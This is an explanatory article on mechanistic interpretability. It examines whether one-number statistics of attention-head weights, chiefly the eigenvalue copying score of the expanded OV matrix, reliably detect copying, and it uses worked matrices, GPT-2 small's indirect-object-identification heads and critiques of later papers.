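# Summary Statistics of Model Weights as Detectors of Mechanisms

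## Attention heads, their weight matrices and the idea of a one-number summary

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study the insides of trained neural networks to work out which computations they perform. A network's weights are the numbers set during training, and a summary statistic is a single number calculated from them. Researchers have proposed using such statistics as detectors, where a high value should mean that part of a language model carries out a particular operation, such as copying a word from earlier in the text. The idea took shape when Elhage, Nanda and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic analysed very small language models in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021) and looked for a way to detect copying automatically. They chose a statistic but said they found it "hard to pin down exactly what the right notion is".

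A one-number summary is appealing mostly because it takes little work. Researchers don't have to choose test sentences or run the model, and they can use the same few lines of code for every component of a given type.

### From tokens to logits

Transformer language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Much of the work on weight statistics concerns GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019. The model has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, a width of 768, and 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, according to Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*.

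The embedding is a table that turns each token into a vector of 768 numbers. That vector is the starting value of the residual stream, a running sum at the token's position to which every layer adds its output. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix turns the sum into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary, and the model converts these into probabilities for the next token. Raising a token's logit by 1 multiplies the ratio of its probability to any other token's by about 2.7.

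Attention heads are the only parts of the model that move information between positions. The other main component, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), works on each position separately. A head has four weight matrices. The query matrix $W_Q$ acts on the vector at the current position, and the key matrix $W_K$ acts on the vector at each position up to and including the current one. The dot product of a query and a key, after scaling and normalisation, gives the attention weight from the current position to the key's position. The value matrix $W_V$ compresses the attended vector to 64 numbers, and the output matrix $W_O$ expands these back to 768, which the head adds to the residual stream.

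Elhage and colleagues grouped the four matrices into two products:

$$W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K \qquad\qquad W_{OV} = W_O W_V$$

The QK matrix determines where the head attends, and the OV matrix determines what it writes once it attends there. This separation can cause errors. Suppose a single head helps to complete both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". It attends back to "keep" from either "in" or "at", but what it then writes depends only on "keep". So it also raises the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues often found errors of this kind in their one-layer models.

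### Why the products and not the factors

If every value weight in a head is doubled and every output weight is halved, the head computes exactly what it did before. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) writes out this rescaling for both the value-output and query-key pairs of matrices. Rescaling the query and key weights this way scales their gradients in opposite directions, so it can change a ranking of heads by gradient size without changing the model's function.

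Rescaling is the simplest case. For any invertible 64 × 64 matrix $S$, replacing $W_O$ with $W_O S$ and $W_V$ with $S^{-1} W_V$ leaves the product $W_O W_V$ unchanged. *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (Nguyen and Montúfar, 2026) uses the same identity for a two-layer linear network with 2 × 2 matrices, where the weights can change in four independent directions without changing the function. With 64 inner dimensions, there are 64², or 4,096, such directions for each of a head's two products. A statistic computed from $W_V$ alone would therefore depend partly on an arbitrary choice among equivalent weights. For this reason, *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025) treats the two products as the canonical description of a head and compares them when matching the heads of two separately trained models.

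In newer designs, fewer changes to a head's weights leave its behavior the same. Many current models use rotary position embeddings, which rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on position. With these embeddings, general changes to the query-key pair no longer cancel, but rescaling still does. The value-output pair is unaffected. Under grouped-query attention, several heads share their keys and values, so a change to the shared weights cancels only if it is offset in every head in the group.

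### The expanded OV matrix

The individual entries of $W_{OV}$ have no fixed meaning, because rotating the whole residual stream, together with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, would change them without changing the model's behavior. Tokens do have fixed meanings, so Elhage and colleagues multiply the OV matrix by the unembedding $W_U$ on the left and the embedding $W_E$ on the right. This gives the expanded OV matrix, $W_U W_O W_V W_E$, which maps each attended token to a change in every token's logit.

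Take a vocabulary of three tokens, "Mary", "New" and "York", and a head with two inner dimensions instead of 64. Let the reading half of the head, $W_V W_E$, turn "Mary" into (1, 0), "New" into (0, 1) and "York" into (0, 0). Let the writing half, $W_U W_O$, convert the first inner number into −2 on the logit of "Mary", and the second into +3 on "New" and +4 on "York". Multiplying the halves gives this matrix:

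| Change in the logit of | attending to "Mary" | attending to "New" | attending to "York" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Mary" | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| "New" | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| "York" | 0 | 4 | 0 |

Each column belongs to one attended token. When the head puts all its attention on "Mary", the logit of "Mary" falls by 2. Full attention to "New" raises the logit of "New" by 3 and that of "York" by 4, so the head partly copies the token and partly completes the name of a city. Attention to "York" has no effect. If the head splits its attention evenly between "Mary" and "New", the two columns each count half, and the logits of "Mary", "New" and "York" change by −1, +1.5 and +2. The diagonal holds each token's effect on its own logit.

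Four quantities from linear algebra recur in nearly every proposed statistic, and all of them are easy to compute here.

An eigenvalue of a matrix is a number λ for which the matrix turns some nonzero vector into λ times itself. The example matrix turns a mixture of 3 parts "New" and 4 parts "York", written (0, 3, 4), into (0, 9, 12), which is 3 × (0, 3, 4), so 3 is an eigenvalue. "Mary" alone gives the eigenvalue −2, and "York" alone gives 0. Elhage and colleagues interpret a positive eigenvalue as a sign that some combination of tokens raises the logits of that same combination. The trace is the sum of the diagonal entries, −2 + 3 + 0 = 1, and always equals the sum of the eigenvalues.

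Singular values measure how far a matrix stretches vectors along a set of perpendicular directions, regardless of which way the resulting vectors point. The nonzero columns in the example are perpendicular, so the singular values are the column lengths: √(3² + 4²) = 5, 2 and 0. The Frobenius norm measures the overall size of the matrix and is the square root of the sum of all squared entries, here √(4 + 9 + 16) ≈ 5.4.

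Singular values and norms don't show whether a head promotes or suppresses a token. If the −2 in the table were +2, the head would promote "Mary" instead of suppressing it. The singular values and the Frobenius norm would stay the same, but the trace would rise from 1 to 5. Statistics for copying and suppression therefore use the eigenvalues or the diagonal. The best known is the eigenvalue copying score, which divides the sum of the eigenvalues by the sum of their absolute values. For the original table, it is 1/5.

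### Why anyone wants a single number

In GPT-2 small, the same table has 50,257 rows and 50,257 columns, which makes about 2.5 billion entries for one head and about 364 billion for all 144. Each head has only 98,304 value and output weights, and because everything passes through 64 inner dimensions, the rank of the matrix (the number of linearly independent columns) is at most 64. The largest entries can be striking, but a few entries out of 2.5 billion are a poor guide to what the head mostly does.

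The low rank also reduces the computation needed to find the eigenvalues. Reversing the order of two factors doesn't change the nonzero eigenvalues of their product, so we can multiply the halves of the head in the opposite order and work with a 64 × 64 matrix. In the toy example, the reversed product is a 2 × 2 diagonal matrix with diagonal entries −2 and 3, which are the two nonzero eigenvalues.

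The expanded matrix describes only the path from a token's embedding, through this head, directly to the logits. In a one-layer model without MLPs, a head's output comes entirely from that path. In GPT-2 small, a head in layer 10 receives the embedding plus everything the ten earlier layers have added to it, and later layers process the head's output. Layer normalisation, which rescales the residual stream before each component takes it as input, adds a factor that varies with the input. Elhage and colleagues fold the rest of that operation into the neighbouring weights and set the varying factor aside.

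### Weight-level statistics, behavioural scores and detectors

A weight-level statistic is calculated from the weight matrices alone, while a behavioural score requires running the model on text and measuring what a head attends to or writes. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) computed several behavioural scores by giving GPT-2 small 100 random tokens followed by the same 100 again. The previous-token score is the average attention from each token to the one just before it. The duplicate-token score is the average attention from a token in the second half to its earlier occurrence. The average attention from a token in the second half to the token that followed its earlier occurrence identifies induction heads, which continue repeated sequences.

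In *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026) argue for studying weights because behavioural results depend on the inputs someone chose, whereas weights can show properties that hold for any input. However, an OV matrix shows only what a head would write if it attended to a token, not whether it ever does. Perhaps for that reason, researchers long used weights mainly to confirm what they had found by other means. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024) observes this about earlier work that projected head weights onto the vocabulary, and proposes to infer what heads do directly from such projections.

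Discovering a mechanism with a statistic requires more than confirming one. A statistic used as a detector needs a stated concept to detect, and the concept can be ambiguous even for the toy matrix. Attending to "New" raises "New" but raises "York" more, and whether this counts as copying depends on how copying is defined. Someone also has to choose the threshold above which the statistic counts as high.

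The statistic also needs a null distribution, which is the set of values it would be expected to take, and how often, if the mechanism were absent. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes to get one by applying the same method to randomised versions of the model. The p-value is then (k + 1)/(n + 1), where n is the number of randomised models and k is the number that score at least as high as the real one. If none of 99 randomised models reaches the real model's score, the p-value is 1/100.

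Choosing what to randomise is harder than it looks. Yamagiwa and colleagues calculated how much the subspaces that two heads read from or write to would overlap if both subspaces were random. For GPT-2 small, the expected overlap is 64²/768, or about 5.3 on a scale that runs to 64. Yet even the pairing of weight types that came closest to this baseline had a visibly different spread, and the researchers caution against using the baseline for significance tests. Trained weights can differ from random ones for many reasons unrelated to the mechanism in question.

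### The usual test answers: indirect object identification

Finally, a detector needs labelled cases, which are heads whose function is known from other evidence. For attention heads, these come largely from one task, indirect object identification (IOI), in one model, GPT-2 small. The model must continue a sentence in which one of two names recurs, such as "After Anna and Paul reached the office, Paul handed the letter to". The right answer is "Anna", the name that does not recur. Wang and colleagues tested GPT-2 small on over 100,000 sentences built from templates and found that it gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, with an average difference of 3.56. The task is still in use, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7% accuracy for the same model on its own set of prompts.

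Wang and colleagues used path patching to find the heads responsible. They replaced a head's output, along chosen paths only, with its output on a sentence containing three unrelated names, and measured how much the logit difference changed. Using these measurements and the heads' attention patterns, they identified 26 heads in seven classes. Each head is labelled by its layer and its number within that layer, both counted from zero.

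| Class | Heads | Role in the task |
|---|---|---|
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | attend to the remaining name and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | attend to names and lower their logits |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | steer the name movers away from the repeated name |
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | attend from a repeated token to its earlier occurrence |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | signal the repetition by another route |
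| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | pass information about a token to the next position |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | mostly take over when the name movers are removed |

The labels rest mainly on interventions in the running model, so they are a reasonably independent check on statistics computed from weights. Yamagiwa and colleagues use them this way, ranking pairs of heads by a weight statistic and checking how many labelled heads appear near the top. They summarise precision (the share of flagged heads that carry a label) and recall (the share of labelled heads that are flagged) over all possible thresholds.

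The labels are less reliable as a complete list of what the model's heads do. The 26 heads alone reproduce 87% of the full model's logit difference, but Wang and colleagues ran a targeted search and found sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model very differently, so other heads must contribute. Wang and colleagues also chose the backup name movers by a cut-off they acknowledge is arbitrary, and they lacked time for the weight-level checks that would have confirmed the induction and duplicate-token heads.

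An unlabelled head may also do the same job as a labelled one. Yamagiwa and colleagues found that GPT-2 small has many more previous-token and induction heads than duplicate-token heads. They recomputed the scores for the first two classes, labelled any unlabelled head among the top ten in each, and ended with 36 positives among 144 heads. They also replaced duplicate-token head 0.10 with 0.5, which scored highest in their replication. They gave each head only one label, though many have several functions. Head 10.7 is labelled a negative name mover but has a high behavioural score for induction, so a weight statistic that flagged it as an induction head would be counted as wrong even though it matched the head's measured behaviour.

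## Copying: the eigenvalue score and its competitors

Copying was the behaviour that Elhage and colleagues most wanted to detect automatically, partly because it was so common. The largest entries of the expanded OV matrices in their one-layer models showed that most heads used much of their capacity to raise the logit of the token they attended to and, to a lesser extent, the logits of similar tokens. The QK matrices limited this copying by making heads attend back only to tokens that could plausibly come next.

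Copying is easy to express in linear algebra. A head that copies a vector maps it to a positive multiple of itself, which makes the vector an eigenvector with a positive eigenvalue. A head that maps countries to their capitals has no comparable shortcut, because its input and output differ and someone has to specify how.

### What a positive eigenvalue means

An eigenvector of the expanded OV matrix is a combination of tokens. If its eigenvalue is positive, the combination raises its own logits. Elhage and colleagues very roughly describe it as a set of tokens that promote one another. The set could be as broad as all plural words or as narrow as the capitalisations of one word. Most eigenvectors have both positive and negative entries, so there are usually two opposed sets, such as male and female words. Attending to a word in either set then tends to raise the logits of its own set and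 lower those of the other.

As a formula, the eigenvalue copying score is

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_i \lambda_i}{\sum_i |\lambda_i|}$$

The score is 1 when all nonzero eigenvalues are real and positive, and −1 when all are real and negative. Doubling all the weights leaves it unchanged. The complex eigenvalues of a real matrix come in pairs $a \pm bi$ whose imaginary parts cancel in the numerator, so the score is always real. The pair 3 ± 4i adds 6 to the numerator and 10 to the denominator, so a matrix with no other nonzero eigenvalues scores 0.6. If four tokens form a cycle in which each promotes only the next, the eigenvalues are 1, i, −1 and −i, and the score is 0.

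*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage et al., 2022) describes the score as a measure of what fraction of the eigenvalues are positive rather than negative. This description is exact only when the eigenvalues are real and equal in size. The score is then $2p - 1$, where $p$ is the fraction that are positive. Otherwise, larger eigenvalues count for more. A matrix with eigenvalues 10, −1, −1 and −1 scores (10 − 3)/(10 + 3) = 7/13, or about 0.54, although only one eigenvalue in four is positive. With the same signs but equal sizes, the score would be −0.5.

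Positive eigenvalues also don't imply that the OV matrix is symmetric, although *Coinductive guide to inductive transformer heads* (2023) concludes that they do. The 2 × 2 matrix with rows (1, 1) and (0, 2) has eigenvalues 1 and 2 but isn't symmetric. This matters because a matrix whose eigenvectors are not perpendicular can have only positive eigenvalues and still lower the logits of some tokens that the head attends to.

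### From 50,257 dimensions to 64

A short proof shows why a 64 × 64 matrix is enough to find the nonzero eigenvalues of the expanded matrix. The expanded matrix is the product $AB$, where $A = W_U W_O$ is 50,257 × 64 and $B = W_V W_E$ is 64 × 50,257.

Suppose $ABv = \lambda v$ for some nonzero $v$ and nonzero $\lambda$, and let $w = Bv$. Then

$$BAw = B(ABv) = \lambda Bv = \lambda w.$$

The vector $w$ can't be zero, because $Aw = ABv = \lambda v$, which is not zero. So $\lambda$ is also an eigenvalue of $BA$, which is only 64 × 64. The same argument with $A$ and $B$ swapped shows that every nonzero eigenvalue of $BA$ is also an eigenvalue of $AB$, and repeated eigenvalues occur equally often in both. The other eigenvalues of $AB$, of which there are at least 50,193, are all zero and add nothing to either sum in the score.

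The small matrix is $W_V (W_E W_U) W_O$. The product in brackets is 768 × 768 and the same for every head, so it needs to be computed only once per model. According to Elhage and colleagues, the choice of algorithm for such matrices often determines whether a calculation is painfully slow on a GPU or instantaneous on a CPU. Reordering the product this way preserves the nonzero eigenvalues and the trace, but not the singular values or the Frobenius norm, which generally differ between $AB$ and $BA$.

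### Ten heads out of twelve

Elhage and colleagues judged what counts as a high score by comparing their models' attention heads with Ginibre matrices, whose entries are independent draws from a normal distribution, much like a network's weights before training. The eigenvalues of these matrices are spread symmetrically around zero, and many are complex. The comparison is inexact because an expanded OV matrix is a product of several matrices, but they found that the eigenvalues in their randomly initialised models followed much the same pattern.

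A random head with 64 dimensions would seldom score above 0.05 or below −0.05. If the entries of an $n \times n$ Ginibre matrix have variance 1, the trace has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{n}$. For large $n$ the eigenvalues fill a disc of radius $\sqrt{n}$ in the complex plane almost evenly, so their average absolute value is about $2\sqrt{n}/3$. The score is the trace divided by the sum of these absolute values, so its standard deviation is about $3/(2n)$, which is 0.023 for 64 dimensions.

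The trained heads looked very different against that background. Many had positive eigenvalues, and Elhage and colleagues judged 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model to be "significantly copying". They got the same impression from reading through the expanded matrices.

This is good evidence that training had pushed the eigenvalues in a positive direction, but weaker evidence that the score works as a detector. The model had one layer and no MLPs, and the researchers gave no numerical cut-off for "significantly" and did the check by eye themselves. There were also ten positives and only two negatives, so the result gives little indication of how often the score would flag a head that doesn't copy.

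### Other ways to define a copying matrix

The most obvious alternative is the diagonal of the expanded matrix, which shows how each token affects its own logit. Elhage and colleagues found that the diagonal entries of their heads leaned strongly positive. Adding them up gives the trace. To prove that it equals the sum of the eigenvalues, write the characteristic polynomial of an $n \times n$ matrix $M$ in two ways:

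$$\det(xI - M) = (x - \lambda_1)(x - \lambda_2)\cdots(x - \lambda_n)$$

The coefficient of $x^{n-1}$ on the right is minus the sum of the eigenvalues. The determinant on the left is a sum of products that each take one entry from every row and column. A product that includes an off-diagonal entry leaves out at least two diagonal entries, and since $x$ occurs only on the diagonal, such a product contains at most $x^{n-2}$. The $x^{n-1}$ term therefore comes only from $(x - m_{11})(x - m_{22})\cdots(x - m_{nn})$, where its coefficient is minus the sum of the diagonal entries. The sum of the diagonal entries therefore equals the sum of the eigenvalues.

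The trace is thus the numerator of the eigenvalue score, and the two always have the same sign. Without the denominator, the trace grows with the size of the weights, so a head with large weights and a slight tendency to copy can have a higher trace than a head with small weights that only copies.

Elhage and colleagues also considered measuring how often a token raises its own logit more than any other token's, which is the share of columns in which the diagonal entry is the largest. A looser version accepts a diagonal entry among the $k$ largest, so that a head isn't penalised for raising the same word with a capital letter or a leading space. The advantage of using ranks is that adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the ranks within a column or the model's probabilities, whereas it does change the trace and can change the eigenvalues. The disadvantage is that every token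 in the vocabulary counts equally, so fragments of computer code that hardly ever occur in ordinary text matter as much as "the".

*Copy Suppression* (2023) applies the rank test with the sign reversed, looking for diagonal entries that are the most negative in their columns. It also replaces the embedding $W_E$ with the first MLP's output on that embedding, because in GPT-2 small this MLP transforms each token's vector before the later heads receive it. The MLP is not linear, but applying it to each token separately still gives a matrix with one column per token, so the 64 × 64 shortcut still works. A head in GPT-2 small therefore has at least two eigenvalue scores, one with the first MLP and one without.

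*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2021 proposal as using the number of positive real eigenvalues rather than the ratio. This count doesn't depend on the size of the eigenvalues, and it can jump when the weights barely change. For example, the 2 × 2 matrix with 5 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere has two positive real eigenvalues. If the off-diagonal entries become −0.1 and 0.1, the eigenvalues become 5 ± 0.1i and the count drops from two to none, while the ratio only falls from 1 to 0.9998. To turn the count into a proportion, one must also decide whether to include zero eigenvalues. In GPT-2 small, at most 64 of the 50,257 eigenvalues can be positive, so the proportion can't exceed 0.13% if the zeros are included.

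### Copying scores that need inputs

The copy score that Wang and colleagues devised for the name movers in the IOI circuit is close to a weight statistic, but it needs tokens from actual prompts. To compute it, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, take the residual stream at a name after the first MLP, multiply it by the head's OV matrix, and apply the final layer normalisation and the unembedding. This simulates a head that attends only to the name. The copy score is the share of samples in which that name's logit is among the five highest.

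Tigges and colleagues used the copy score to find name movers in Pythia, a family of open models with checkpoints saved throughout training. Among heads with a direct effect on the logits, they accepted any that scored above 10%, though they acknowledged that such thresholds can be arbitrary. This threshold is far above chance, since randomly ordered logits would put a given token in the top five of a 50,000-token vocabulary only 0.01% of the time. A stricter baseline would be a head that raises common first names in general. If it favoured 50 names equally, each would reach the top five about 10% of the time without the head copying any of them.

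The same procedure can measure other relations when the target changes. *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation* (2023) checks whether a chosen keyword, such as the number after the one in the prompt, is in the top five.

Olsson and colleagues went further and used the head's own attention pattern. Their behavioural copying score uses sequences of 25 random tokens, excluding the most and least common ones. They calculate the head's direct effect on the logits, subtract the mean and set negative values to zero. The score then compares the increase for the attended tokens with the increase for all tokens in the sample. It ranges from −1, when only the logits of other tokens increase, to 1, when only the logit of the attended token increases. They average the score over ten sequences.

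In small attention-only models this score correlated well with the eigenvalue score, but the two necessarily differ on suppression. This score sets decreases to zero, so a head that lowers the attended token and a head that merely raises unrelated tokens can both score −1. Olsson and colleagues also report that they mistakenly left the start-of-sequence token out of their test sequences, which made some heads score anomalously low.

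### The trace method in ReDeEP

Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024), in *ReDeEP*, needed a copying score for a much larger model, Llama 2 7B. They wanted to know why it sometimes contradicts a correct document it was given to answer from, or adds claims the document doesn't support. They suspected that heads that copy from the document were part of the explanation. They described the 2021 method as finding the proportion of positive eigenvalues, and devised a substitute because they thought that method took too much computation for large models.

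Sun and colleagues start from the trace, reasoning that a positive trace suggests more positive than negative eigenvalues. They then use the Gershgorin circle theorem, which defines a disc in the complex plane for each row of the matrix. The disc is centred on the row's diagonal entry, and its radius is the sum of the absolute values of the row's other entries. Every eigenvalue lies in at least one of these discs. They count the outliers among the edges of all the discs, meaning edges more than 1.5 interquartile ranges below the first quartile or above the third. They rank the heads by number of outliers, fewest first, and by the absolute value of the trace, largest first, and add the two ranks.

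Avoiding eigenvalues doesn't save computation. Each head in Llama 2 7B has 128 inner dimensions, so the shortcut requires only the eigenvalues of a 128 × 128 matrix. The discs take more computation because their radii depend on every off-diagonal entry, and with a vocabulary of 32,000 there are about a billion of those per head.

A positive trace also doesn't imply that most eigenvalues are positive. If a head has 128 nonzero eigenvalues, one equal to 128 and the other 127 equal to −1, its trace is 1 even though more than 99% of those eigenvalues are negative. The eigenvalue score is also positive, but only 1/255.

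The discs are unlikely to fix this. Suppose a diagonal entry is 3 and the other 31,999 entries in its row have an average size of 0.1. The disc then has a radius of about 3,200 and covers large positive and negative values, so it doesn't show the signs of the eigenvalues. An outlying edge mostly means that a row has unusually large entries.

Taking the absolute value of the trace is the most serious problem for a copying score, because it can give a matrix that copies and a matrix that suppresses the same rank. For example, a matrix in which every token raises its own logit by 1 has the same absolute trace and number of outliers as one in which every token lowers it by 1.

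Sun and colleagues nevertheless found that a head's score had a correlation of 0.41 with how much more its attended context resembled the model's output in truthful responses than in hallucinated ones. Replacing the attention scores of the 32 top-ranked heads with random numbers also harmed the model's predictions on truthful responses more than doing the same to other heads in the same layers. The top-ranked heads evidently matter when the model uses a document, but it is less clear that they matter because they copy, since large weights of either sign would also put a head near the top. Sun and colleagues suggest that copy-suppression heads may cause some of the errors, and those heads could easily rank as copying heads on their score.

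### Three small matrices

The definitions are easier to compare on matrices small enough to check by hand, so the three examples here use a vocabulary of four tokens. The first is the identity matrix, in which every token raises its own logit by 1 and has no effect on the others. In the second, the tokens form two pairs, and attending to either member of a pair raises the logits of both by 1. The pairs could be "Cat" and "cat", and "Dog" and "dog". The third has 10, −1, −1 and −1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so one token copies itself strongly and the other three suppress themselves weakly.

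| Definition | Identity | Two pairs | diag(10, −1, −1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eigenvalues | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2, 2, 0, 0 | 10, −1, −1, −1 |
| Eigenvalue copying score | 1 | 1 | 7/13 ≈ 0.54 |
| Trace | 4 | 4 | 7 |
| Tokens that raise themselves most | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 (all tie) | 1 of 4 |
| Tokens in their own top two | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Positive real eigenvalues | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| ReDeEP: absolute trace | 4 | 4 | 7 |
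| ReDeEP: outlying disc edges | 0 | 0 | 0 or 2 |
| Top-5 copy score | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The top-5 score is meaningless here because there are only four tokens. The last entry for the discs depends on which common quartile rule one uses. The differences among the other rows are more interesting.

The third matrix ranks as the best copier by trace, although three of its four tokens lower their own logits. It ranks last on every other informative measure except the strict rank test. In a real vocabulary, this pattern would correspond to a head that strongly copies a small group of tokens, perhaps names or digits, and weakly suppresses everything else. A user who cares about names might want to flag such a head, but one who wants to know its effect on a typical token would not. Many other mixtures of copying and suppression give the same eigenvalue score of 0.54, so the score can't identify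 this pattern.

The eigenvalue score can't distinguish the second matrix from the identity, while the strict rank test rejects it completely and the top-two test accepts it completely. The count of positive eigenvalues falls from four to two because the head now preserves only which of the two pairs the attended token belongs to, not which of the four tokens it is.

### Copying a property instead of a word

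The pairs in the second matrix are a small example of what Elhage and colleagues often saw in models slightly larger than the ones they analysed. Some heads in those models "copy" a mixture of gender, plurality and tense from nearby words, which helps the model choose pronouns and conjugate verbs.

Suppose that attending to either "king" or "he" changes the logits of "king", "he", "queen" and "she" by +1, +3, −1 and −3, and that attending to "queen" or "she" has the opposite effect. The matrix of these effects has one nonzero eigenvalue, 8, so its eigenvalue score is 1, the maximum. But only "he" and "she" raise their own logits most, since "king" raises the logit of "he" more than its own, and "queen" does the same for "she". If thousands of other nouns behaved like "king", the share of tokens passing the rank test would fall almost to zero, while the eigenvalue score would stay at 1.

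Elhage and colleagues thought that such heads copy "in some very meaningful sense", and the eigenvalue score reflects that view. The head takes in a gender and writes out the same gender. But this is the wrong sense of copying for someone who wants to know whether a model can repeat a name or a password from its context, and the rank test is the better choice for that. Calculating both takes little compute and is worthwhile, since a high eigenvalue score with a low rank score suggests a head that carries over some property of a word and not the word itself.

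Other heads repeat a word without scoring well on either measure. Tokenisers usually have a single token for a name with a space in front, such as " Ralph", but may split the same name into "R" and "alph" when there is no space. Elhage and colleagues found heads that attend from "R" back to " Ralph" and then make "alph" more likely. A reader would call this copying, but the entry from " Ralph" to "alph" is off the diagonal, so it adds nothing to the trace and counts against the head in a rank test.

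Elhage and colleagues wrote that matrices with positive eigenvalues are "copying on average", and that this is strong evidence but not proof of copying in every reasonable sense. They said that none of the alternatives they tried was clearly robust either. They kept the eigenvalue score as a working definition because it agreed with the other definitions and with what they saw in the matrices.

### Use of the score in recent work

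Olsson and colleagues stopped relying on the score for larger models a few months after its introduction. They explained that eigenvalue analysis becomes much more complicated in large models with MLPs, and instead defined induction heads by their behaviour on repeated random tokens.

In *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, Adhikari (2025) applied the score to a model even smaller than the original ones, with one layer and two heads, trained on a symbolic version of the IOI task. The model had a vocabulary of eight tokens and four inner dimensions per head, and it reached perfect accuracy. Adhikari calls the score the "fraction of positive eigenvalues", but reports values of −0.06 and −0.65 for the two QK matrices, and a fraction can't be negative. The eigenvalues reported for the first matrix are −5.2 and 2.3 ± 1.6i. They sum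 to −0.6 and their absolute values sum to 10.8, which gives −0.06, so the calculation is the usual ratio under a misleading name.

Adhikari describes the first head in that model as a copying head. Half of the eigenvalues of the second head's OV matrix are real and positive, and the other half are complex with negative real parts. Adhikari interprets this as copying along some directions and inverting along others. The ratio would average the two tendencies, whereas Adhikari's plots of the individual eigenvalues show both. Such plots are practical for four eigenvalues per head and still manageable for 64.

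Recent papers also use "copy" in different senses, which matters when comparing their results. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) uses "copy head" for a head that attends one position back, that is, a previous-token head. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) measures two "copy circuits" from attention maps, one by how much a repeated token attends to its earlier occurrence and the other by how much it attends to the token after that occurrence. Both definitions concern where a head attends, so a head could satisfy either one whether its OV matrix scores 1, 0 or −1.

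Work on larger models tends to use prompts. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) multiplies a head's attention to each position by how far the head's output from that position points towards the correct answer. Like the eigenvalue score, this takes account of what the head writes, but only for a particular answer in a particular prompt. It can also detect heads that retrieve an answer in different words, which a test based on the diagonal would miss. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) uses attention statistics to assign heads their roles in a copying circuit, and uses weights only afterwards, to check that the heads are connected as expected.

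Researchers who start from the OV matrix don't always reduce it to a single number. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) applies a singular value decomposition to heads in GPT-2 and Pythia and converts the resulting vectors into lists of tokens. These lists can show that a head deals with names or places, but someone has to read them for every head of interest.

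## Matrices that mislead the copying scores

The eigenvalue copying score can reach its maximum for a head that lowers the logit of a token it attends to. Elhage and colleagues mentioned this possibility without giving an example, but two tokens are enough to build one. As before, columns are attended tokens and rows are the tokens whose logits change.

### A token that lowers its own logit

$$M_1 = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & -3 \\ 2 & 4 \end{pmatrix}$$

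The trace of this matrix is 3 and its determinant is (−1)(4) − (−3)(2) = 2. The eigenvalues sum to the trace and multiply to the determinant, so they are 1 and 2, and the score is 3/3 = 1. Yet the first column shows that attending to token 1 lowers the logit of token 1 by 1 and raises that of token 2 by 2.

This happens because the eigenvectors, (3, −2) with eigenvalue 1 and (1, −1) with eigenvalue 2, are only 11 degrees apart. Token 1 is the vector (1, 0), which equals (3, −2) − 2 × (1, −1). Both parts are longer than their sum because they mostly cancel. The matrix leaves the first part unchanged and doubles the second, which gives (3, −2) − 4 × (1, −1) = (−1, 2). Neither part changes direction, but doubling the second changes the first entry of their sum from 1 to −1.

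In a symmetric matrix the eigenvectors are perpendicular and this can't happen. If the unit eigenvectors are $q_1, \dots, q_n$, the diagonal entry for token $i$ is

$$m_{ii} = \sum_k \lambda_k\, q_{k,i}^2,$$

and the squares $q_{k,i}^2$ add up to 1 over $k$. Each diagonal entry is therefore a weighted average of the eigenvalues, and positive eigenvalues force every token to raise its own logit. The Schur–Horn theorem gives the exact range of possible diagonals. For a symmetric 2 × 2 matrix with eigenvalues 1 and 2, they are the pairs (d, 3 − d) with d between 1 and 2.

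If a matrix need not be symmetric, its eigenvalues fix only the sum of its diagonal. By Fillmore's theorem, any square matrix that isn't a multiple of the identity can be changed to have any diagonal with the same sum while keeping its eigenvalues. For example, the matrix with rows (−t, −t − 2) and (t + 1, t + 3) has eigenvalues 1 and 2 for every t. Setting t = 1 gives $M_1$. With t = 100, token 1 lowers its own logit by 100, but the score is still 1.

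The theorem also preserves the rank, so it applies to matrices as large as those in GPT-2 small. For some choice of weights, embedding included, a head could have 64 positive eigenvalues and no negative ones while 50,256 of the 50,257 tokens lowered their own logits. Training is unlikely to produce anything so extreme, but we can't rule it out from the eigenvalues alone.

### A perfect score for a side effect

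$$M_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.1 & 10 \\ 0 & 0.1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Both eigenvalues of $M_2$ are 0.1, so its score is also 1. Attending to either token raises that token's own logit by 0.1, but attending to token 2 also raises the logit of token 1 by 10. A head like this might complete "New" with "York" and still get a perfect copying score because it has a slight tendency to repeat both words.

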